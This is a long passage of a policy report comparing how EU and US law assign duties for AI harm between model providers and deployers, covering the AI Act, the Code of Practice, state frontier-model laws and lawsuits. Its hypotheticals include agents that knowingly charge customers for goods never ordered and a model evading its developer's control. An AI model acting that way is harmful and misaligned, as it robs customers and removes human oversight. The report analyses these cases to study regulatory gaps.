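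Storing the records with the customer is a reasonable compromise, but it means the customer's staff are the ones who find out which alerts were false alarms. Unless they share the results, neither the provider nor a regulator can learn how accurate the provider's detection is.

Commercial secrecy is harder to defend than privacy when the information concerns only the model. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that providers have wide discretion over which changes to released models they disclose, and that some also restrict outside testing by contract. Cohere's terms, for example, restrict benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and news reports linked the cutoff to benchmarking. A shop that suddenly gets more complaints may be unable to tell whether its customers or its model changed. *Silent Updates* proposes requiring providers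 to disclose changes above numerical thresholds, but predicts that they will resist because thresholds would raise costs and expose them to more audits.

### What shared incident records would settle

Deployers and providers could combine what they know without exchanging whole conversations. For each failure, they could share the model version, the company that sold access, the kind of task, the harm, the deployer's limits at the time, and what ended the problem. Outsiders could then judge whether the model or the deployers' choices caused the failures. If 40 unrelated companies report the same failure on one version and it stops when the provider replaces that version, the fault was probably in the model. If the failure happens only at companies that let the agent act without approval, deployers could have prevented it.

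Incident counts also need usage figures. Suppose deployers report 40 serious errors with one version of a model, which handled 80 million tasks, and 10 with another, which handled 5 million. The second version has fewer reported errors but four times the error rate, at 2 per million tasks instead of 0.5. Deployers would supply the error counts, but the task totals would have to come from providers and cloud companies.

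The records would still be biased towards deployers who look for problems. A hospital that checks 5,000 of its assistant's answers each month will report more errors than one that checks 50, even if its assistant is safer. Each deployer would have to report how many cases it checked and how it chose them. Otherwise, a regulator that ranked hospitals by reported errors would penalise the careful ones and discourage checking.

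## How European Union law divides the duties

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets separate duties for AI systems and general-purpose models. AI systems are finished products, such as a CV-sorting tool or a refund agent, and the duties depend on what the system is for. For general-purpose models, the heaviest duties depend mainly on how capable the model is. The rules for systems resemble Khlaaf's method of judging each use in its context, while the rules for models go part of the way towards making the provider responsible for total risk. Neither set of rules necessarily covers a fault that is shared by many products built on the same model and does a little harm in each of thousands of ordinary uses.

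### Who counts as a provider or a deployer

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines two kinds of provider under the Act. The first is a company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. The second is a company that develops an AI system and either markets it or puts it to use under its own name. A company is still a provider if it charges nothing or pays someone else to do the development. A *downstream provider* is the provider of a system with a built-in AI model. A *deployer* is any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

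One company can have several of these roles. If the online shop builds its refund agent on a rented model, it is the agent's provider, a downstream provider and a deployer. If it buys a finished agent from a software company, the software company is the downstream provider and the shop is only a deployer. OpenAI provides both ChatGPT and the model inside it, and it could not avoid the duties for models by selling only ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company that builds its own model into a product on the EU market generally places the model on the market too.

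Someone at home who asks a chat product about chest pain is not a deployer under the Act, so any legal duties for that conversation fall on the provider.

A company that retrains someone else's model can become a model provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the rough threshold at a third of the computation used in the original training. A shop that adjusts a model to its customer service style would use a tiny fraction of that amount.

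### Systems and their intended purpose

The Act bans a few practices, and most of its duties for systems apply to *high-risk* uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, and assisting in robotic surgery. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its *intended purpose*, which its provider states in the instructions and sales material. A benefits office's assistant that assesses who is eligible for benefits is high-risk, while one that only answers questions about deadlines probably is not, even if both run on the same weights.

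The provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce its risks, test it, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer has fewer duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

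The instructions therefore act as a legal operating envelope. Under the Act, the system's provider writes the limits and the deployer has to stay within them, whereas in the World Economic Forum's profile the deployer writes them. A company that sells a CV-sorting tool to 500 employers has to consider how all 500 will use it, so this track covers more than a single deployment. But the company doesn't have to consider the tutoring apps and loan-assessment tools that others have built on the same model.

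A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a personnel manager started using a general chat assistant to rank job applicants, the employer would probably take on all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, including technical documentation, even though it knows little about how the assistant works.

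The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original provider to give the employer technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. These duties do not apply if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a provider whose customer ignored the warning, but it also gives every provider of a general assistant a reason to add such a prohibition to its terms. The employer would then have all the duties and no right to the provider's help.

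### Models and their capabilities

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of every size. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give downstream providers the information they need, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has *systemic risk*.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use. Because "use" includes what customers do with the model, this last duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring providers to consider total risk.

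According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the presumption, but only on the basis of the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Evidence that hardly anyone uses the model would not be enough.

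A regulator can apply a threshold based on computation before the model has any users, which is a practical advantage. But like the capability thresholds in companies' own frameworks, it does not reflect how many people use the model.

### Where the Act counts reach

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) includes reach. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, be able to spread at scale along the value chain from the model's provider through downstream providers to users, and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

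A smaller model can also come under Article 55 because of how widely it is used. The Commission can designate a model below the computation threshold if its capabilities *or its impact* are equivalent to those of the most capable models. Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its page *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, lists technical criteria such as the number of parameters and the size of the training data, but also the number of registered end-users and the model's impact on the EU market due to its reach. The Act presumes that this impact is high once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

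Ten thousand is a low number for a popular model. The 10,000 shops in the earlier example would be enough to trigger the presumption if they were all in the EU. But the presumption settles only one criterion, which the Commission must weigh with the others before designating the model.

Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, allows the general thresholds to take account of how many users a model may affect. The Commission could then set a lower computation threshold for a model with 50 million users than for one with 500 users.

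### The dispute over reach and capability

In March 2025, independent experts were drafting a code of practice for model providers. That month, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen to object that the draft made it voluntary for providers to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, and the eighth had represented the member states' governments.

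They separated two decisions. The first is which models to regulate, and they thought either capability or reach could bring a model under Article 55. The second is which risks the provider then has to assess, and they thought these included all the systemic risks the model may pose to health, safety, fundamental rights and society. They said the draft wrongly used the test for the first decision to narrow the second. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires the largest online platforms to assess a broad range of risks to society. Under that law, a platform qualifies by its number of users, however simple its technology.

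The opposing argument relies on the wording of Article 3(65), which says a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act defines those as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On this reading, a model's wide reach can make such a risk large enough to count as systemic, but it can't make a risk systemic if the risk isn't specific to those capabilities. If an old, cheap model tells a million people the wrong deadline for a tax return, the harm comes from the model's popularity, so the risk wouldn't be systemic.

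Under the narrow reading, however, designating a model for its reach would achieve almost nothing. Suppose the Commission designates a modest model because 20,000 companies use it. The provider would have to assess the model's systemic risks, but the model would have none, because none of its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The negotiators' reading avoids this problem but makes the word "specific" nearly redundant. An explanation by the European Commission somewhat supports their reading, since it describes systemic risks as large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. Unless the legislature changes the wording, the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision on which reading is correct.

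The leading models are both highly capable and very widely used, so their providers have Article 55 duties on either reading. For them, the dispute is about which harms they have to assess.

### What the Code of Practice asks providers to estimate

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), whose final version appeared in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet their duties under Article 55. Signing is voluntary and doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act. The Omnibus regulation describes such codes as having limited legal effect, although a provider can rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

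The final Code partly addresses the negotiators' complaint. Signatories must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decide which of the risks they identify are systemic. They must always treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But the Code adopts the narrow reading on the disputed point. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the fact that it grows with the model's reach is only a "contributing" characteristic.

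Several of the Code's provisions do cover more than a single deployment. In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used, and those with few or no safeguards. Anthropic, for example, would have to consider Mythos 5 when assessing Fable 5, because Mythos 5 is the same model without the safety classifiers. The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes the number of business users and end-users, counting people who use the model through another company's product. It also includes a tendency to invent information, and interactions with other AI systems.

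For each systemic risk, the provider has to estimate the probability and severity of harm, which are the two components of expected harm. The estimate can be numerical, such as a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, or qualitative, such as "moderate".

After release, a provider has to monitor the model inside its own products. For other companies' products, Samwald and colleagues list methods that the provider has to take into account, such as collecting users' feedback, supplying incident forms, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. The provider also has to tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers, how people use the model. If a change in use seriously undermines the provider's case that the risks are acceptable, it must revise its report. For its most capable models, it normally has to revise the report at least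 every six months.

The provider then has to decide whether the risks are acceptable, and this decision can again leave out reach. For the four compulsory risks, it has to define *risk tiers* by the model's capabilities, as most companies' safety frameworks already do. The tiers may also include other measures, such as estimates of risk, but don't have to. A model can therefore stay in the same tier for manipulation while its users grow from 10 million to 500 million. The growth might still require the provider to revise its report, since the Code treats a material change in use as a possible reason to do so.

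The Code also requires the provider to show that the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. It gives no method for combining the separate risks into an overall one, and a provider that has rated three of them "low" and one "moderate" cannot add those ratings together.

EU law doesn't require anyone to estimate a model's total risk. A provider that signs the Code has to estimate each systemic risk and judge them all together, which is more than any deployer has to do. Each such judgement covers large-scale dangers from the advanced capabilities of one provider's model and leaves out most ordinary mistakes.

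### Who has to tell whom

Both the provider and the authorities depend on information from companies that use the model. The Act creates several duties to pass information on.

| Who has to inform | Whom | About what |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Downstream providers | What the model can and can't do, acceptable uses, and how to integrate it |
| Model provider | AI Office | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents, if the model has systemic risk |
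| Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers | Instructions, including the system's accuracy and known risks |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The system's provider and national authorities | Dangers and serious incidents |
| Provider of a high-risk system | National authorities | Serious incidents |

Downstream providers must receive enough information to have a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum this information must cover, such as the tasks the model is meant for, the formats it accepts, and the origin of its training data. The list does not include how often the model makes a given kind of mistake. A provider could warn that its model "may produce inaccurate information", and the shop would still not know whether to expect one invented policy in 100 conversations or one in 100,000.

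For high-risk systems, the Omnibus strengthens this flow of information. The company that builds the system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from this duty, but not suppliers of general-purpose models, so even a provider that gives its weights away must make such an agreement. The Omnibus also makes breaches of this duty subject to fines, which under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company, whichever is higher.

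Much less information has to go back to the model's developer. A hospital that discovers a serious fault in a high-risk triage system has to tell the system's provider and the authorities, and the provider has to tell the authorities. Neither has a direct duty under these articles to tell the model's developer, even if the fault is in the weights and affects 50 other products. A contract may require it, and a sensible downstream provider would tell the developer anyway.

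The Code is meant to make up for this. Signatories must tell downstream providers and users how to report incidents, and must themselves look for incidents in the news, police reports, research and incident databases. They have ten days to report a death and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These rules apply whether or not the use was high-risk, so they cover the case of the person who asked a chat product about chest pain. But the deadline starts only when the provider learns that its model was involved, and the family may never mention the conversation to anyone.

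### A fault that no duty catches

The earlier example of the model that invents refund policies can illustrate harm that these duties don't cover. If all 10,000 shops that use the model are in Europe, it invents about 14,600 policies a year there. If each invented policy costs a customer €60, customers lose €876,000 a year.

A refund agent isn't a high-risk system, so the Act doesn't require the shop to test it for this fault, keep logs or report mistakes. The shop does have to support its staff in learning about AI, and the agent's provider has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. Neither duty would reveal that the agent invents one or two policies a year.

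The model's provider has to assess systemic risks, but invented policies probably don't qualify. Weaker models invent things too, so it is hard to argue that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A lawyer could reply that companies only let a model talk to customers unsupervised because it is so capable, and that the Code lists the tendency to invent information as a source of systemic risk. A provider would still have good grounds for leaving the fault out of its assessment.

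No one has to report the fault as a *serious incident* either. The Act limits that term to outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A customer who loses €60 has not obviously suffered any of these. The definition concerns a malfunction of "an AI system", and each shop has its own system, so adding up the losses of 14,600 customers would require reading the definition broadly.

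The Act has a term for repeated harm. A *widespread infringement* can consist of the same unlawful practice occurring at the same time in at least three member states, and the provider of a high-risk system has only two days to report one. But a single operator has to be responsible in such cases. The 10,000 shops are separate operators, and most of them trade in only one country. A regulator might argue that the model's provider committed one infringement by releasing a faulty version, but would have to show that the provider itself broke a law that protects individuals.

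Each customer can still complain to the shop or sue it, because the Act preserves existing consumer rights and claims for compensation. A consumer authority that receives enough complaints may also investigate. But most people won't sue over €60, and these remedies deal with one shop or one country at a time.

The Commission says that most AI systems pose limited or no risk, which is a reasonable description of the refund agent. The Act's light treatment of such systems also spares small companies a lot of paperwork. But nobody has to check whether the total harm stays small when a very large number of low-risk systems share the same fault.

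### Safeguards that apply to every system of a kind

Two newer rules deal with widespread harm without requiring anyone to estimate it. The first requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The Omnibus gave systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply. Marking may limit the general loss of trust in photographs, which no deployer's risk assessment would capture. The rule won't stop a fraudster who removes the mark or runs a downloaded model that never adds one.

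The second rule, which also took effect on 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the law if it markets a system to make such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it from the system without serious technical changes and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material. An advertising agency can therefore lawfully use a badly protected image generator for ordinary work, while the company that sold it the generator may be liable.

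The provider's duty here depends on what all its users might foreseeably do, while the deployer's duty depends on its own actions. That division works because regulators can describe the forbidden output in advance. Such a rule would be much harder to write for bad advice, since the same sentence about a drug can help one patient and injure another.

### Enforcement starts with the models

Model providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the Office's approach during that first year as very cooperative (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 24 August 2026, the Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. According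 to Mätzler, it expects these providers to have their documentation ready, and either to have signed the Code or to comply in some other way.

The AI Office can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These orders are stronger than the recommendations that the EU's financial authorities can make to banks' critical suppliers.

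The duties for high-risk systems, at least for uses such as hiring and credit, were due to begin on the same day in August. Less than a month before that date, the EU postponed them, explaining that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their national authorities.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
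| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the AI Office |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Most duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, exams and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Most duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

From August 2026 to December 2027, the AI Office can therefore demand a provider's assessment of systemic risk, while employers and banks have no duty under Article 26 to monitor their systems or report what goes wrong. The provider has to judge the effects of a model's use while the law requires the least information from those who use it. Employers still have to obey laws on discrimination and data protection, and any company can report faults voluntarily. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers and tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

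Starting with the models had some advantages. Large providers are far fewer than deployers, so a small office can supervise them, and correcting a fault in the model fixes it for everyone who moves to the new version. Duties without usable standards would also have produced a lot of poor paperwork. But an authority that starts with the models needs other sources of information about deployments. The AI Office could ask providers for user numbers, the main kinds of use, and the share of traffic they can't observe. Under the Code, providers already have to record what they know about how customers integrate the model.

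The delay will also have effects after 2027. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before its deadline doesn't have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems have to comply by August 2030 in any case. A company might launch a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 and replace the model inside it a year later because the old version has been retired. The regulation doesn't settle whether a new model counts as a significant change. If it does, the exemption ends then, but if it doesn't, the tool could run for years on weights that nobody has assessed under the high-risk rules. This will matter for almost every system that runs on a rented model.

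Supervision will remain divided even when all the duties apply. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems whose provider also made the model, such as a company's own chat product. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the products that companies build on another company's model. If one model makes hiring tools in 12 countries reject the same kind of applicant, each country's authority may receive a few reports, and the AI Office will recognise the pattern only if somebody combines them.

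That would be easier if each report named the model. The Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems, but the details providers must register don't include a separate entry for the general-purpose model inside. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for providers' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Commission could add fields for the model's name and version to that template without changing the law. The template still wouldn't cover refund agents, because their providers don't have to write such a plan.

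## How United States law divides the duties

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. General laws on contracts, defective products, discrimination and consumer protection apply to AI, and a few states have also passed AI laws. California, New York and Illinois put duties on companies that develop the most advanced models, while Colorado does so for those who build or use tools for decisions such as hiring and lending.

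| Law | Position in December 2026 | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of frontier models |
| New York, RAISE Act | Begins 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Begins 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits a year later | Developers of frontier models |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Begins 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers of tools for important decisions about people |

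### A misread date

Suppose a new version of a model reads day-first dates as month-first. A shop's refund agent using that model reads 03/04 on a delivery slip as 4 March instead of 3 April, and refuses the customer a $200 refund because the request seems too late.

The same thing happens once in each of 100,000 deployments, so customers lose $20 million in total. No deployer gets more than one complaint. Most deployments are shops, but some are hiring tools, where the misreading puts false gaps in the CVs of people who have worked abroad.

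### California's single incident

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Any developer of a covered model, regardless of revenue, must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

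A business that pays to use a developer's model has no duties under SB 53. The law even uses "deploy" to mean a developer making a model available to others.

To count as catastrophic, a risk must meet three conditions. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must be one "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model". And the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

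The misread dates meet none of the three conditions. The losses total $20 million, far below $1 billion, and each deployment would have to lose more than $10,000 for the total to exceed $1 billion. Misreading a date is not a crime. These two conditions already exclude this flaw and most ordinary mistakes, so the single-incident condition makes no difference to them.

A worse flaw could make the new version's agents knowingly charge customers for goods they never ordered. If the agents took $12,000 in each of the 100,000 deployments, the total would be $1.2 billion. A human who did this would be guilty of theft. Whether SB 53 covered the risk would then depend on whether the thefts counted as one incident or 100,000.

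The law doesn't define "incident", but its drafting history favours a narrow reading. In July 2025, the bill covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The final law keeps only "single incident". According to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), legislators had narrowed the bill, including various definitions, to address opponents' concerns. A lawyer could still argue for a broad reading by treating the release of one faulty version as a single event and citing a clause that tells courts to construe the act liberally.

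The legislature chose to leave out courses of conduct, and a court could easily conclude that thefts spread over a year are one. The broad reading is more plausible if all the money is stolen within hours of an update. The EU's definition of systemic risk, by contrast, expressly includes a model's reach.

The reporting duty is slightly wider than the definition of catastrophic risk. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured, the developer must report it, even though the harm is far below the 50-person threshold. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report that combines anonymous information about the incidents it has reviewed, each of which must have been serious on its own. The state's attorney general must produce a similar report on what developers' employees have disclosed about catastrophic risks and breaches of the law,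 but neither report has to include a total of smaller harms.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but neither it nor anyone else is required to reconsider the definition of "catastrophic risk".

Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, describes SB 53 as a set of disclosure, reporting and transparency duties. The narrow definition is easier to defend in a law of that kind, because a developer could not sensibly publish an assessment of every small error its model might make. The maximum penalty is also modest, at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

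### New York's change of definition

New York's legislature first passed a broader law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property, that a large developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. The $1.2 billion in thefts could have qualified even if they took a year, because the model would have acted without meaningful human intervention and done something that would be a crime if a human did it.

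The original text also barred a developer from releasing a model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A provider would have had to consider the thefts before release, and its estimate would have had to account for how many customers would use the model.

The governor signed this version in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier text and adopts California's definition almost word for word, including its reference to a single incident. It also drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and lowers the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

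The change removed the only American definition that could have covered a very large loss made up of many separate losses, though uniform definitions save companies from preparing different assessments for each state.

New York kept some differences from California that may prove useful. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and large developers will pay for it. The office's yearly reports, which begin in 2028, may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, along with proposals to change the act. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it would be well placed to find out which of them rely on the same model, although the act doesn't require it to.

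Illinois became the third state to regulate frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Unlike California's and New York's laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor will check whether the developer complies with its own framework. According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), these frameworks concern mass casualties or property damage from weapons assistance, autonomous attacks, or a model's escape from its developer's control. An auditor could therefore find that a developer complied with its framework even if its model made ordinary errors, such as misreading dates.

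Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. If so, the national standard does not cover ordinary mistakes, which are left to other laws.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's 2024 law, by contrast, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also required yearly impact assessments. The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then challenged it in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026.

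On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned at the time that xAI's lawsuit might delay the law.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives developers and deployers separate duties. It covers technology that materially influences a *consequential decision*, which is a decision about a person's access to education, work, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential public services. It drops the earlier law's duty of care and impact assessments.

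A developer must tell deployers what its tool is for, what data it was trained on, as far as the developer knows, and what its known limitations are. It must also notify them of any update likely to change the tool's results in a way that matters for its intended use. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role. That person can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer. They can also correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

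These rules wouldn't help the customers who lost refunds, because shopping is not on the list. They would help a Colorado job applicant whose CV seemed to have a gap. The applicant could point out the mistake, and a person who compared the CV with the tool's output would probably notice the misread date. The employer would have fixed one case, but wouldn't be legally required to tell the developer or the state.

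The version number could still help someone find the pattern. If 40 rejected applicants gave their letters to the same lawyer, and all 40 employers had used the same version of the same tool, the lawyer would have good reason to suspect the tool. But the letters are required to identify only the hiring tool, so if several tools run on the same faulty model, the letters may not show the connection.

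The model's provider may have no duties. A chat product is outside the law if its terms of use forbid using it for consequential decisions and nobody markets or configures it for them. A company that supplies a component counts as a developer only if it intended the component for tools used for such decisions, and not if someone built it into one without the company's actual knowledge. This is fair to a supplier who was deceived, but it also gives providers a reason not to ask what their customers do.

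Colorado law addresses more directly who pays. If a decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination laws, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer. Suppose a court finds that the misread dates unlawfully disadvantaged applicants from other countries, and holds the employer 70% responsible for never checking rejections and the tool's developer 30% responsible. The employer would pay $7,000 of a $10,000 award and the developer $3,000. The developer pays only if the employer used the tool as intended.

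A contract can't shift either company's share of the liability to the other, except that a developer that met its duties may still protect itself against uses it never intended. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that this liability may lead companies to keep the risk management that the legislature no longer requires. That seems plausible for large developers, because applicants to many different employers could bring the same claim against them.

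Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to inform and explain, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A developer that failed to tell 500 employers about an important update might owe up to $10 million if a court counted each missed notice separately. The penalty would then grow with the number of deployments, which is rare. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

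### Suing over $200

The California, New York and Colorado laws all leave existing rights to sue intact. The customer with the delivery slip can sue the shop for breaking its own refund policy. The shop is unlikely to escape liability by blaming its software, a defense that failed for Air Canada. But as in Europe, few customers will sue over such a small sum.

Product liability law seems better suited to a repeated fault, because it holds a manufacturer responsible for a defect no matter whom it injures. American courts have only begun to decide how far it covers AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the chatbot app Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The court also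 let her pursue Google as an alleged component supplier. It did not decide whether any of the claims were true.

The component theory could in principle make a model's provider liable for harm the model causes in other companies' products. But customers who lost refunds would face a further obstacle, because product liability law generally covers injuries and property damage, not purely financial losses. They would probably have to rely on consumer protection law or on contracts, and they have no contract with the model's provider.

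Law firms won't take a case worth $200, but many would consider one that joins enough of these claims to be worth $20 million. In a *class action*, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, and the court must first find that the claims have enough in common.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how this can work against a company that supplies many deployers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software, was rejected every time, and sued Workday rather than the employers. In May 2025, a federal court in California provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a *collective action*, which people over 40 could choose to join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Although the employers were different, the court thought the applicants' claims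 raised a common question, whether Workday's recommendation system put older applicants at a disadvantage. The court had not yet answered that question, and it could still break up the group later.

Workday sells a hiring product, so it is closer to a downstream provider than to a company that supplies only a model. A model provider with 100,000 deployments of many kinds would have a stronger argument that the cases differ. Some shops had staff check refusals, some had told the agent which date format to expect, and some had no limits. Variety in operating envelopes may help keep failures from happening together, but it also makes the resulting claims harder to join in one lawsuit. The customers could answer that a single test of the model would prove the misreading for all of them.

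Many shops' terms also require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator, and American courts usually enforce these clauses. A provider that isn't a party to the terms may find it harder to rely on these clauses.

One advantage of a lawsuit over the regulatory schemes is that, once it gets far enough, the court can order the provider and the deployers to hand over records they would not have shared voluntarily, and the lawyers can then piece them together. But somebody has to suspect a common fault first. If only 5% of the customers received compensation, the companies would pay $1 million for a flaw that cost the public $20 million, and the provider would have little financial reason to look for the next one. Deployers whose insurance excludes AI would have to pay their share themselves.

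### What Washington has done

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions the order as part of a continuing dispute over who should govern AI. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws, but it can't repeal them. An agency can override state law only with power that Congress has given it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order, including in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

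Congress could override the states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In late October, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

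Regular audits of four large providers could reveal more than the states' published frameworks do. They could reveal the misread dates only if the auditors looked at everyday errors as well as catastrophic dangers.

California and New York have prepared for federal rules by letting their officials designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that meets the designated standard also satisfies the state's reporting duty, though New York would still require copies of the reports.

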